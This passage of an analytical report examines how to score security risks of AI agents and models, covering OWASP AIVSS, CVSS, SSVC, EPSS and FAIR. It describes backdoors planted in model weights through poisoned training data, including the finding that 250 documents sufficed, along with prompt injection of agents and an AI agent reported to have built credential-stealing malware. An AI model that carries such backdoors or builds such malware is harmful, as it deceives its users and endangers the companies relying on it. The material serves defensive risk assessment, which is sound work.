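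A different number for "limited" can reverse a ranking. Suppose two agents have the same flaw, with a CVSS score of 4.0 and a published exploit:

| Agent | Factors | AIVSS if "limited" counts as 0.5 | AIVSS if "limited" counts as 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | Five fully present, five absent | 6.9 (Medium) | 6.9 (Medium) |
| Office assistant | One fully present, nine limited | 7.2 (High) | 5.9 (Medium) |

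Both values keep absent, limited and full in the right order, but the company would fix the office assistant first with 0.5 and the coding agent first with 0.25.

Reading the results by band doesn't solve this problem, because the bands come from the same arithmetic. Goal manipulation at 7.1 and memory manipulation at 8.9 are both High despite being 1.8 points apart, while the water plant at 9.2 falls in a different band from memory manipulation despite scoring only 0.3 points higher.

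The 8.9 is also sensitive to small changes in the inputs. If the team had given the agent in the memory example 0.5 for changing identity instead of 0, the score would have been 9.1 and the rating Critical. OWASP gave that factor 0.5 in the previous version of AIVSS, for a nearly identical example.

### How much the previous version differed

Version 0.5 used a simpler formula, which averaged the CVSS score with the factor sum and multiplied the result by a threat multiplier, normally 0.97. OWASP argued at the time that the average gave a "more balanced and differentiated risk picture". The factors in version 0.5 were almost the same as those in version 0.8, but they included planning towards a goal instead of the use of plain language.

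Similar scenarios scored very differently under the two versions:

| Example | CVSS in both versions | Version 0.5 | Version 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory manipulation | 5.8 | 5.7 (Medium) | 8.9 (High) |
| Critical systems interaction | 6.9 | 5.8 (Medium) | 9.2 (Critical) |
| Supply chain | 9.3 | 5.0 (Medium) | 9.7 (Critical) |

Under the old formula, a flaw with a high CVSS score could score lower in an agent than in ordinary software, which contradicts the idea that agents make flaws more dangerous. In the supply-chain example, an attacker plants malicious code in a library and takes over any computer that runs it, yet averaging lowered the flaw's rating from Critical to Medium. Version 0.8 fixes this by preventing a score from falling below the CVSS score unless there is mitigation.

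The team also reassessed the supply-chain scenario, raising its factor sum from 1.0 to 6.5, but the new formula affected the score more. It gives 9.4 even with the old factor sum, while the old formula gives only 7.7 with the new sum.

A company that scored its agents with version 0.5 therefore can't compare those scores with newer ones. An agent whose score rises from 5.8 to 9.2 may be no more dangerous than before.

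### What the factors are good for

The list of factors is more useful than the final number. To fill it in, a team has to write down what an agent is allowed to do, which a published CVSS score leaves out. For example, a flaw with a CVSS score of 5.0 would score 5.5 (Medium) in a search tool with a factor sum of 1, and 8.9 (High) in an agent with a factor sum of 8.

The factors also show when an assessment is out of date. OWASP tells companies to score a system again after adding tools, memory or other agents. A team that looks only for newly published flaws might not notice that an old flaw became much worse when the agent was given access to the payment system.

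When most of a score comes from the uplift, OWASP recommends restricting the agent instead of focusing on the flaw. The company can remove tools, shorten the agent's memory or require human approval. In the goal-manipulation example, removing long-term memory and self-modification would lower the score from 7.1 to 5.5.

OWASP adds that patching such a flaw without restricting the agent "will not materially reduce AIVSS risk". This is true of the score only because the formula would still give 6.3 if a patch reduced the CVSS part from 2.1 to 0. In practice, a patch that removed the flaw would stop the attack. The better argument for restricting agents, made in OWASP's list for language-model applications, is that no reliable patch exists for prompt injection, so it helps to limit what a fooled agent can do.

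Following this advice hardly lowers the score of a severe flaw. If the company with the email assistant made employees approve every outgoing message, autonomy would fall from 1 to 0, but the score would fall only from 9.3 to 9.2. The drop would be that small even though the approval step might stop nearly all thefts. Assessors could also count the step as partial mitigation, which would lower the score to 7.6. How much the safeguard lowers the score therefore depends mostly on which part of the formula the assessor counts it in.

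Companies should therefore keep the factor scores with each result. A score of 9.3 by itself doesn't show whether to repair the software or take away a permission. In version 0.8, the final number is the main output, and OWASP's reporting rules make the breakdown by factor optional, though its template for machine-readable reports requires it.

### Has anyone tested it?

There seems to be no published test of whether agents with higher AIVSS scores suffer more attacks or greater losses. The closest thing to an independent test measures whether different people get the same result, and it uses a version of the old averaging formula.

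In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) studied Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which lets AI agents shop and pay for people. They scored 48 threats, then asked eight specialists from universities and industry to rate a sample of 25. Each specialist rated 15 of these, choosing values for the CVSS metrics and the ten factors without seeing a final score. The researchers calculated the severity bands themselves, so arithmetic mistakes by the specialists couldn't affect the results.

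The specialists' ratings fell in the same band as the original assessment in 111 of 120 cases, or 92.5 percent. The CVSS users surveyed by Wunder and colleagues were much less consistent, but they were rating difficult cases, and the payment specialists had a detailed scoring guide and two practice examples.

The averaging formula probably helped too, because when two people's CVSS scores differ by a whole point, their final scores differ by less than half a point. Agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.80, where 1 is perfect, but with only 25 threats, the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.52 to 0.98.

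Assessors might agree even more often with version 0.8, because it puts so many flaws in the top bands. Suppose two assessors give the same flaw CVSS scores of 7.5 (High) and 9.3 (Critical). With a factor sum of 8, their AIVSS scores are 9.4 and 9.8, both Critical. The final rating no longer shows their disagreement, but it also wouldn't show a real difference in severity between two flaws with those scores.

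The payments study also illustrates how much the choice of formula can matter. In a system with one shopping agent, a replay attack, in which somebody reuses a valid payment authorisation, had a CVSS score of 8.9 and a factor sum of 4. The old formula gave it 6.3 (Medium), while version 0.8 gives 9.3 (Critical) with the same inputs. Aviv and colleagues built demonstrations only of the threats that scored High, so they did not build one for replay.

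OWASP has compared AIVSS with expert opinion, but the result is hard to interpret. In December 2025 it surveyed contributors to the project, who ranked goal manipulation among the three most severe risks. The document reporting the survey puts goal manipulation last in a list that OWASP says is in descending order of severity, and its worked example has the lowest score of the ten. That example is a mild case in which an assistant gives inaccurate answers, so its score of 7.1 doesn't represent the whole category. OWASP calls the survey an "external validation signal", but the respondents weren't external, since they had helped write the scoring system.

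A real test would compare scores with what happened to the agents afterwards. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) could supply some of the cases. It has 451 records within the scope of OWASP's Top 10 for agents, and it states that the categories are not severity scores. Assessors who don't know the outcomes could score the flaws behind these incidents, and researchers could then check whether higher scores go with greater harm.

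The registry would need sorting first, because it includes research demonstrations as well as attacks, and 350 of the 451 records belong to more than one category. It also couldn't show how many agents with equally high scores were never attacked. Measuring that would require companies to score their agents in advance and report years without incidents as well as the incidents themselves.

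## Why are model supply-chain threats hard to score?

AIVSS's supply-chain example, in which an attacker plants malicious code in a library, scores 9.7, up from 9.3 under CVSS. Engineers can read such code, work out what it does and remove it, but they can't do the same with a model's weights, which may be billions of numbers with no readable meaning.

The small company from the opening example sorts its email with a model from a public site, and nobody there knows who trained it. A model like this has usually passed through many hands:

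training data → training → weights → changes by other developers → hosting site → loading library → application and its tools

An attacker can tamper with any step in a model's supply chain. The original developer gathers text, much of it from web pages that strangers wrote, and trains the model on it. Other people may train the model further, compress it or convert it to another file format, then upload the result under a new name. The company downloads a copy, loads it with libraries that volunteers or other companies maintain, and connects it to the mail server.

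OWASP's supply chain entry, ranked fourth, covers tampered files, libraries and weights alike, but they differ in ways that matter for scoring:

| | Model file that runs code | Compromised library or tool | Backdoor in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker adds | A program inside the file | A program inside a release | A hidden response to a trigger |
| When it acts | When somebody loads the file | When somebody installs or runs the release | When the trigger reaches the model |
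| How defenders find it | They inspect the file | They inspect the release | No reliable test exists |
| How they remove it | They delete the file | They return to a clean release | They retrain or replace the model |
| Public record | Sometimes a CVE | A CVE or a malicious-package number | Usually none |

### Model files that run code

Because formats such as pickle can carry a program, loading a model file can amount to running a stranger's software.

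ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes an attack that the security company JFrog discovered. On 24 November 2026 an account on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, published what looked like a small version of Meta's Llama. The files contained a program that stole passwords and keys from the machine that loaded them. An AI agent had built the attack and leaked its own keys by testing it on its own machine. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day. JFrog found no real victim, and the attack has no CVE.

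Only two of the 13 repositories were disguised as usable models. The others were tests or places to put stolen data, so counting repositories would overstate the number of attacks.

CVSS can describe this kind of attack fairly well. Under version 3.1, an assessor might decide that the attacker needs no account but needs a user to load the file. The losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability are all High, because the attacker's program can do whatever the user can. The score is 7.8 if the assessor treats the downloaded file as a local attack and 8.8 if they treat it as a network attack. Assessors may disagree about which applies, but both scores are rated High.

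Other malicious models have reached more people. Düzgün's *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan found five malicious models, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. According to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), two contained a Windows trojan, and the other three were meant to make AI agents fetch and run a script.

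The word "victims" in Düzgün's title is too strong, because some people who downloaded the files may never have run them. Five repositories in 3.27 million is about one in 650,000, but that rate is a poor measure of a company's risk, because companies don't choose models at random and the scan could count only the attacks it recognised.

### A compromised library

LiteLLM, a library that gives developers access to hundreds of language models through a single interface, has over 95 million downloads a month (Paganini, *Malicious LiteLLM versions linked to TeamPCP supply chain attack*, 2026). On 24 March 2026, attackers published two versions containing malware on PyPI, the main public site for Python packages. They uploaded the malware at 10:39 UTC, and PyPI quarantined it at 13:38 (NHS Digital, *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise*). In those three hours, people or their automated systems downloaded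 a compromised version more than 40,000 times (InfoQ, *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information*, 2026).

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the attack to an earlier one, in which a compromised copy of Trivy, a security scanner, exposed an access token. The same exposure led to malicious releases of a second package, telnyx.

*Two litellm versions published containing credential harvesting malware* (2026), an advisory in OSV's public database of open-source vulnerabilities, reports that the malware collected passwords, access keys for cloud services and code repositories, and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets. Anyone who ran the package should assume the attackers have every credential it could reach, so a company has to replace those credentials as well as remove the package.

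CVSS can describe this attack too. With confidentiality, integrity and availability impacts all rated High, the version 3.1 score is 9.8 (Critical) if no user has to take part and 8.8 (High) if installing the package counts as user interaction. This resembles the dispute over EchoLeak. Assessors might disagree because a developer may type the install command or an automated system may run it.

However, neither of these scores is official. OSV's record, last modified the day after the attack, has a malicious-package ID but no CVE or severity score. This may be because CVEs are mainly for flaws, and a deliberately malicious release isn't a flaw in the usual sense. A company that ranked its problems by published CVSS score would have had no score for LiteLLM on the day of the attack.

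Tools for AI agents, such as the poisoned OpenClaw skill, raise the same problem as libraries. Once someone finds a malicious tool, engineers can take it apart and describe what it does.

### Why CVSS fits a backdoor badly

Suppose the company's email model has a backdoor. To fill in the CVSS metrics, an assessor needs to know what the trigger is, who can get it into an email and what the model does in response. The company doesn't know any of this. Here are some version 3.1 scores for the same downloaded model, assuming that anyone can send the trigger by email:

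| What the weights contain | Losses | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | None | 0 |
| The model marks a few fraudulent emails as safe | Low integrity | 5.3 (Medium) |
| The model reveals private mail | High confidentiality | 7.5 (High) |
| The model gives the attacker control of connected systems | All High | 9.8 (Critical) |

The last two rows need a model that can send messages or use tools, so the company can rule them out if its model only sorts mail. The company can't choose between the first two. CVSS is meant to score known flaws, and here the main uncertainty is whether there is a flaw.

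For the same reason, a backdoored model usually has no CVE. It usually has no patch either, because nobody knows which of its weights to change, whereas a programmer can delete the malicious lines from a library. Further training may weaken a backdoor, but an owner who doesn't know the trigger can't directly confirm that the backdoor is gone.

Testing for a backdoor is difficult because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears in its input. If the trigger is any three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are a trillion possible phrases, and a million random tests would cover one in a million of them. Testers don't have to guess at random, but they may get no sign that a guess is close. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted backdoors in several models and found that phrases resembling the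 trigger mostly produced normal behaviour. In one set of experiments, the backdoored models also scored about as well on standard benchmarks as models trained on clean data.

### Rating the model with OWASP's method

OWASP Risk Rating has a place for likelihood, which the CVSS base score lacks, so it may look better suited to the problem. Suppose the company gives the email model an impact of 8, because criminals could use a backdoor to get fraudulent invoices past its filter. Two assessors then score the likelihood:

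| Factor | Low estimate | High estimate | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill level | 5 | 9 | Knowing who might attack |
| Motive | 1 | 4 | Knowing what they would gain from this model's users |
| Opportunity | 0 | 7 | Knowing whether outsiders could alter the data or weights |
| Size of group | 2 | 6 | Knowing whether only a few developers or any account holder had access |
| Ease of discovery | 3 | 7 | Knowing how visible the developer's weak points were |
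| Ease of exploit | 1 | 5 | Knowing how much tampering this model would take |
| Awareness | 1 | 9 | Knowing whether attackers had heard of those weak points |
| Intrusion detection | 3 | 9 | Knowing whether anyone would notice the trigger being used |
| **Average** | **2.0** | **7.0** | |

Two assessors can agree on everything they have seen of a model and still rate its risk differently, because they make different assumptions about its developer and training data. Suppose both score impact at 8, which is High. One pictures a careful developer with private data and scores likelihood at 2, so OWASP's grid gives Medium. The other pictures an anonymous uploader who used whatever was on the web and scores likelihood at 7, so the grid gives Critical.

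They could choose the midpoint, 4.5, which would make the risk High. That is only the middle of a range they can't narrow, though it would look like a compromise between two opinions. If they follow OWASP's advice to assume the worst case, the risk is Critical. But if the company does this for every model of unknown origin, all of them may be rated Critical, and the ratings will no longer help it choose between them.

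### A likelihood that nobody can observe

A company could improve its estimate of the risk from an ordinary software flaw by looking for evidence of attacks. Security firms watch for attempts to exploit published flaws, and those attempts leave traces. Someone who triggers a backdoor in an email filter may leave only an ordinary-looking email and one wrong answer. Filters make mistakes every day, so the company would probably assume this was a routine error.

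How much a clean test result lowers the estimated risk of a backdoor depends on how often the test detects one. Suppose a company starts with a 10 percent chance that a model has a backdoor and runs a test that never raises false alarms. If the test finds 90 percent of backdoors, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1 percent. If it finds only 2 percent, a clean result lowers the chance to 9.8 percent. Researchers can measure how often a test finds backdoors they planted themselves, but real attackers may use different ones. The company therefore doesn't know how far to lower its estimate, and the initial 10 percent was also a guess.

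Counting known cases doesn't establish how likely a backdoor is, because the number found is the number that exist multiplied by the fraction that testers detect, and neither is known. If 5,000 models had a backdoor and a scan had a 1-in-10,000 chance of detecting each one, the scan would find nothing about 61 percent of the time. An analyst who then entered a low likelihood would be treating undetected backdoors as absent.

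Malware can run on thousands of machines and still almost go unnoticed. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* explains that people discovered the LiteLLM malware because a bug made it keep starting new copies of itself until the machine crashed. Without that bug, the attack might have done much more harm and been missing from public incident counts. A backdoor in a model's weights might not be exposed this way, because it need not run any extra program that could crash.

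### The 250-document study

Until recently, an assessor could justify a low likelihood score for poisoned training data by pointing to the amount of data used to train large models. Researchers usually described poisoning attacks by the share of the training data that the attacker controlled. If an attacker needs a fixed share, the largest models are the hardest to poison, because developers train them on more text and the attacker must place more documents.

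In October 2025, Souly and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this assumption. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the learned numbers in the weights). They trained each size on a standard amount of text, about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text and trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

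The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of more than 50 meant that the text had noticeably broken down.

With 100 poisoned documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked on models of every size, and the increase in perplexity was over 200 by the end of training. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so it is possible to compare this result with the 0.1 percent share that earlier work had assumed:

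| Model size (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | Documents needed for a 0.1% share | Share taken up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | about 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | about 24,000 | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | about 83,000 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | about 155,000 | 0.00016% |

For the largest model, the fixed-share assumption overstates the number of documents an attacker needs by a factor of about 600. It also wrongly implies that this number grows with the training set. If the number stays roughly constant, a larger training set gives attackers more places to put their documents without making the attack harder.

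Smaller experiments gave similar results. The researchers continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German in response to a trigger. Success again depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger and refuse them otherwise. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success.

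An assessor who relied on the fixed-share argument should revise the low estimate in the OWASP table. Opportunity might rise from 0 to 7, because the attacker needs some access to the web but not control of a large part of it. Ease of exploit might rise from 1 (theoretical) to 3 (difficult). The average likelihood score would then rise from 2.0 to 3.1, just inside Medium, and the overall risk would rise from Medium to High. But an assessor who thinks that placing the documents takes "special access" would give opportunity a 4. The average would then be 2.75, and the overall risk would stay Medium.

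The study doesn't justify the high estimate. Producing gibberish is much simpler than approving one supplier's false invoices, for example, and Anthropic describes the planted behaviours as low-stakes. The largest model in the study was also small compared with today's leading models. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a backdoor planted in the original training would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and earlier studies of this were inconclusive. In the language-switching experiment, more training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.

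Poisoning was possible even under the old assumption. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's text. This would poison about 0.27 percent of Dolma, a widely used training set, which is more than the 0.1 percent share. The new result matters most for attackers who can't alter that much text.

The study's main limit is that it measured only what happens after somebody has placed the documents. It can't show how many people have tried to place them, so it improves the estimates for two of the eight likelihood factors and leaves the other six as uncertain as before.

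Developers who have a model's training data can check it, but those checks may miss harmful data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that poisoned data with little effect on its own can create a backdoor once clean data is added, so checking each dataset separately may miss the danger. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, showed that harmful training data can pass automated screening and still make a small research model misbehave. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that the filters it tested did not flag how much a dataset would misalign a model. In that case, standard tests could still catch the misbehaviour after training because it was broad. The paper warns that misbehaviour limited to certain conditions would be much harder to catch, and backdoors cause this kind of misbehaviour.

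### Impact depends on later uses

A model's developer can't know how others will use it. One company might use a freely available text classifier to sort newsletters, while a bank uses the same classifier to decide which payment requests a person should check. If both rate the likelihood as Medium, an impact score of 2 for the newsletters makes the risk Low, and a score of 8 for the payments makes it High.

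The environmental metrics in CVSS only partly solve this problem. They work for a flaw in a library because the owner knows what an attacker could do and only has to add how much that would matter in their own system. With a possible backdoor, the owner would first have to guess the planted behaviour. The gibberish that Souly and colleagues produced would be a nuisance in a chatbot but could be dangerous in software that summarises emergency calls.

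An owner's use of a model can also change after the assessment, for instance if the company later lets its email sorter approve refunds.

### A thousand applications with one model

Suppose 1,000 applications each have a 1 percent chance of compromise this year. The expected number of compromised applications is 10, however they depend on one another. What actually happens is very different:

| Arrangement | Chance that none fail | What else can happen |
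|---|---|---|
| Each application has its own model, and the failures are independent | about 1 in 23,000 | Between 4 and 16 fail in about 96% of years |
| Ten independent models, each shared by 100 applications | 90.4% | 100 fail in about 9% of years, and occasionally more |
| All 1,000 applications share one model | 99% | All 1,000 fail in 1% of years |

Every application has the same likelihood in all three arrangements. If its impact is also the same, it gets the same score, whether the owner uses a matrix or calculates an expected loss. The score isn't wrong for a single owner, who faces a 1 percent chance in each arrangement.

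The difference matters to anyone responsible for many of the applications, such as an insurer, a regulator or a large company with hundreds of internal tools. If there are enough specialists to help 50 victims at once, independent failures will almost never overwhelm them. With one shared model, 950 victims will be left waiting in the one bad year out of 100. In the other 99 years, the shared model looks safer because nobody has any incidents.

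The last row is an extreme case. An attacker with a backdoor in a shared model still has to get the trigger into each application, and some owners will have limited what the model can do. The LiteLLM attack, for example, compromised only some of the package's downloads. At about 3 million downloads a day, people would normally download the package some 375,000 times in three hours, and the 40,000 compromised downloads are about 11 percent of that. Many of the other downloads were probably of older versions that developers had specified in advance.

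Shared dependence can also be hard to see. Two departments may buy different products that contain the same model under different names, or different models adapted from the same original. Scoring each product separately would not show that both could fail together.

### When the model changes

A score applies only to what the assessor examined. Software has version numbers, so an advisory can name LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 specifically. But a company that had approved LiteLLM without specifying a version might have installed the malware in those releases under its existing approval.

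Models are harder to keep track of because a publisher can replace a model's files without changing its name. In the larger of the two campaigns that Düzgün describes, the attackers published their models and later made the change that activated the attack. Anyone who had assessed the models in between would have needed to reassess them.

Conversely, a dangerous file can outlast the warning about it. By 29 November 2026, Hugging Face had disabled all five models that Düzgün found. But KIberblick reported that one of the files was still available that day on Ollama, another service for downloading models, where it had been downloaded 173 times. Its digital fingerprint matched the malicious file exactly. Copies already downloaded also stayed on people's computers.

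A fingerprint is enough to identify an exact copy of a backdoored model. If somebody trains the model further, nearly every copy they publish will have a new fingerprint, and the backdoor may or may not still work. The old score is then a poor guide to the new model's risk, and anyone who assesses the new model will face the same lack of evidence.

### When a rough score still helps

One reply is that a rough score is better than none. A company that has to score every model will at least discover when it doesn't know who made one, such as the model that sorts its email. OWASP similarly argues that a rating system helps keep a business from being distracted by minor risks while it ignores serious ones that are "less well understood", a description that fits a possible backdoor.

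How precisely a company needs to estimate the chance of a compromise depends on what it will do with the estimate. Suppose a compromise would cost $500,000, and $500 of an employee's time is enough to check who published the model, whether the copy matches the original and whether a well-known developer offers an alternative. The check pays for itself if it lowers the chance of compromise by a tenth of a percentage point. It is probably worthwhile whether that chance is 1 percent or 20 percent, so the company doesn't need to know which.

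Replacing the model for $50,000, however, pays only if it lowers the chance by at least 10 percentage points. That is impossible if the chance is only 1 percent, but if the chance is 20 percent and the replacement removes most of it, the replacement is worth the money. The company therefore needs a likelihood that nobody can supply, and rating the risk Medium or Critical doesn't provide it.

A rough score can also do harm if the company accepts Medium risks without further work, because the low estimate in the OWASP table would then end the inquiry before anyone asked where the model came from. The score is most useful when an unknown origin triggers a check regardless of the number, and when the team can choose a different model afterwards.

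Signatures and inventories of components make it easier to check where software or a model came from, but a trusted source can still supply something harmful. The malicious LiteLLM releases appeared under the real project's name, and Trend Micro reports that the attacker had taken over its maintainers' accounts. A company that checked only the publisher would have accepted the releases and installed the malware. An honest developer with a good reputation may also have trained a model on poisoned web pages without knowing it.

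## What can be used instead of a single score?

A company usually scores a security problem to help with a decision, such as whether to patch a server this week or pay for a safer model. It can often make that decision without a score. But most of the alternatives were designed for ordinary software flaws and work less well for a possible backdoor in a model.

### A decision tree that ends in an action

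Spring, Hatleback and colleagues (2019), in *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response*, proposed SSVC to avoid some of the problems with CVSS. An assessor answers a few questions about a flaw, choosing from fixed options, and the combination of answers determines what to do. CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* gives four questions for organisations that run the affected software:

- Is anyone exploiting the flaw, or is there a public method for doing so?
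- How easily can outsiders reach the system?
- Could attackers automate the whole attack?
- How much harm would it do to people and to the organisation's essential work?

The outcome is Defer, Scheduled, Out-of-cycle (sooner than the normal schedule) or Immediate.

In June, CISA (2026) issued a directive with deadlines for US federal agencies to fix software flaws. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) explains that the directive draws on SSVC. The directive uses four questions with two possible answers each, and CISA assigned each of the 16 combinations a deadline, ranging from three days to the next major upgrade.

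Langflow is a tool for building AI agents. NVD's *CVE-2026-55255* (2026) describes a flaw in it that lets anyone with an account run another user's workflow by supplying the workflow's ID. An agency that uses Langflow would answer the questions like this:

1. Can outsiders reach the server? Only the agency knows. Suppose they can.
2. Is the flaw on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities? Yes, CISA added it on 7 July 2026.
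3. Can attackers automate every step? No, according to CISA's assessment in SOCRadar's *CVE-2026-55255* (2026).
4. Does an attacker get partial or total control? CISA's answer is total.

The agency has three days to fix the flaw and must also check whether attackers have already broken in. CISA's due date was 10 July. If the flaw gave only partial control, the agency would have two weeks, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

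Nobody adds or multiplies the answers, so labelling "partial" and "total" as 1 and 2 gives the same result as labelling them 1 and 10. The deadlines are still a matter of judgment, but anyone who disagrees with one can point to the combination of answers that led to it and argue that the deadline should be different. Mistakes are also easier to find. For example, CERT/CC combines harm to people and harm to the organisation's work into one rating, but its definitions give no rating for a flaw that could both kill one person and stop one essential function.

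SSVC can distinguish between flaws in the same product. MITRE's *CVE-2026-55446* (2026) and MITRE's *CVE-2026-55447* (2026) contain CISA's answers for two more Langflow flaws:

| Flaw | Exploitation | Automatable | Technical impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running another user's workflow | Active | No | Total |
| Making Langflow unusable for everyone | Proof of concept | Yes | Partial |
| Flaw in the components that read files | None | No | Total |

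On a server that outsiders can't reach, the second flaw could wait 60 days. Tenable also reports that in CISA's first analysis of a large agency, 1 percent of cases needed a fix within three days and over 60 percent could wait for the next upgrade. That spread is much more useful for setting priorities than the one in the study of 56 attacks on language models, where SSVC put 47 in the most urgent category.

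CISA's version leaves out the question about harm to people and to the organisation's work, so a Langflow server that drafts newsletters gets the same deadline as one that helps decide benefit claims.

Agencies may also have to find some of the answers themselves. Garrity, in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines*, reports that CISA had assessed only 45.8 percent of CVEs, though Garrity's company sells the missing assessments. Securin's *SSVC Just Got Teeth* objects that the method treats each flaw separately while attackers combine them. It gives the example of two flaws whose fixes could each wait, but which together let an attacker get from a public web server to control of the internal network.

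Prompt injection is hard to classify. Its methods are well known, which CERT/CC counts as a public proof of concept. If an injected email can trigger every action available to an assistant, the technical impact is total. But CERT/CC rates the impact as partial if the chance of total control is low enough, and it doesn't define "low enough" with a number, so an injection that works one time in fifty could receive either rating. An urgent deadline is also of little use if no patch exists.

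Sometimes the customer can't do anything about a flaw. GCVE's *CVE-2026-35435* (2026) records one in Azure AI Foundry, a Microsoft service for building AI applications. Attackers could exploit it automatically to gain total control, and only Microsoft could fix it because it hosts the service. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for US agencies, is requiring suppliers to adopt matching rules by 7 December 2026.

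A downloaded model with an undiscovered backdoor has no published flaw and no evidence of exploitation, so an assessor would give the same answers for it as for a clean model.

### Severity classes by consequence

Microsoft rates flaws in its AI products by what an attacker could achieve. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote an early guide for Microsoft staff on sorting reports about machine learning. Microsoft announced a more formal classification in *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023).

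Microsoft rates prompt injection Critical if an attacker can use it to steal another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. If the user has to click something, the rating drops to Important. The same rule applies to evasion, so the method of attack doesn't change the rating if the result is the same.

Microsoft also rates model extraction, which it calls model theft, as Critical if the model is confidential and Low if it is already public.

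A reviewer can apply such rules in minutes, without weighing sixteen factors. The dispute over whether EchoLeak needs user interaction would remain, though, and its outcome would determine whether the flaw is rated Critical or Important.

The classes describe severity, so they are little help in judging how likely an attack is, although Microsoft also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit. They also reflect one company's view of what counts as a flaw. Microsoft doesn't count extracting a system prompt as a vulnerability, whereas OWASP ranks hidden context exposure eighth. Microsoft doesn't rate the severity of harmful content and only decides whether to investigate it.

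The classification has no row for poisoned training data or a backdoored model. A company could add its own row, such as "Critical if the model can approve payments". The company could then rate the model by what it is able to do, without guessing at the planted behaviour. However, every model with the same permissions would get the same rating, regardless of who made it.

### Evidence that attackers use a flaw

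The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a vulnerability listed as a CVE. Empirical Security's *EPSS Model* defines the estimate as the probability that somebody will observe exploitation activity within the next 30 days, and it changes daily. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center, a machine-learning model calculates it from about 1,400 signals from sources such as exploit databases and threat reports. Because the estimate is a probability, 20 percent means twice the likelihood of 10 percent, whereas doubling a CVSS score has no such meaning.

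Version 5 of EPSS came out on 15 June 2026 and covers all published CVEs, more than 318,000. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports a test of how well it ranks exploited flaws above the rest. Version 5 scored 0.633, up from 0.514 for version 4 on the same data. Random guessing would score about 0.025 and a perfect model 1. The company, which helped create EPSS, also points out that fixing every flaw with a CVSS score of 7.0 or more can mean acting on over half of all CVEs, most of which attackers never use.

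EPSS can lag behind events. On 26 June, Clark's *Understanding Langflow CVE-2026-55255* (2026) used the Langflow flaw as an example of why higher CVSS scores don't always mean more exploitation. CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 7 July. Around 10 July, SIRP's *CVE-2026-55255* (2026) still showed an EPSS estimate of 0.47 percent. SOCRadar later recorded an estimate of 29 percent, higher than for 98 percent of CVEs.

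One miss doesn't discredit EPSS, since attackers can be expected to use about one in 200 flaws with an estimate that low. But a team that relied on EPSS alone would have postponed fixing a flaw that attackers were already using. The estimate also covers attacks anywhere in the world, so it isn't the probability of an attack on a particular company.

CISA's list of exploited flaws is simpler. A flaw is added only after someone has reported real attacks that use it, and since 2021 CISA's *BOD 22-01* has required agencies to fix the flaws listed. Software used to run AI systems now appears on the list regularly. Forkast counts three flaws in AI infrastructure, including one in LiteLLM, among the seven that CISA added on 2 September 2026. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) links the additions to attacks in which criminals stole credentials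 and used victims' machines to mine cryptocurrency.

Both EPSS and the list cover only flaws with a CVE number, so neither could have provided a warning about the malicious LiteLLM releases in March, and neither is likely to help with a backdoored model. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* shows that the federal directive has the same restriction, because it defines a flaw's exploited status by its CVE number. The "Realized" label in MITRE ATLAS doesn't require a CVE, but it describes a technique in general and doesn't show whether a company's own copy of a model is safe.

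### Estimating a range of losses

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) divides a risk into how often a loss happens and how much it costs each time. Assessors estimate a range for each. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws values from these ranges thousands of times to produce a spread of possible losses.

Suppose a company is 90 percent sure that the chance of a leak through its email assistant this year is between 2 and 20 percent. It is also 90 percent sure that a leak would cost between $50,000 and $5 million. If both quantities follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of high values, the middle estimates are 6.3 percent and $500,000. Assuming that the two are independent and that at most one leak happens in a year, a large simulation would give about these results:

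| Result for the year | Share of simulated years |
|---|---|
| No leak | 91.9% |
| A leak that costs less than $1 million | 5.6% |
| A leak that costs $1 million to $5 million | 2.1% |
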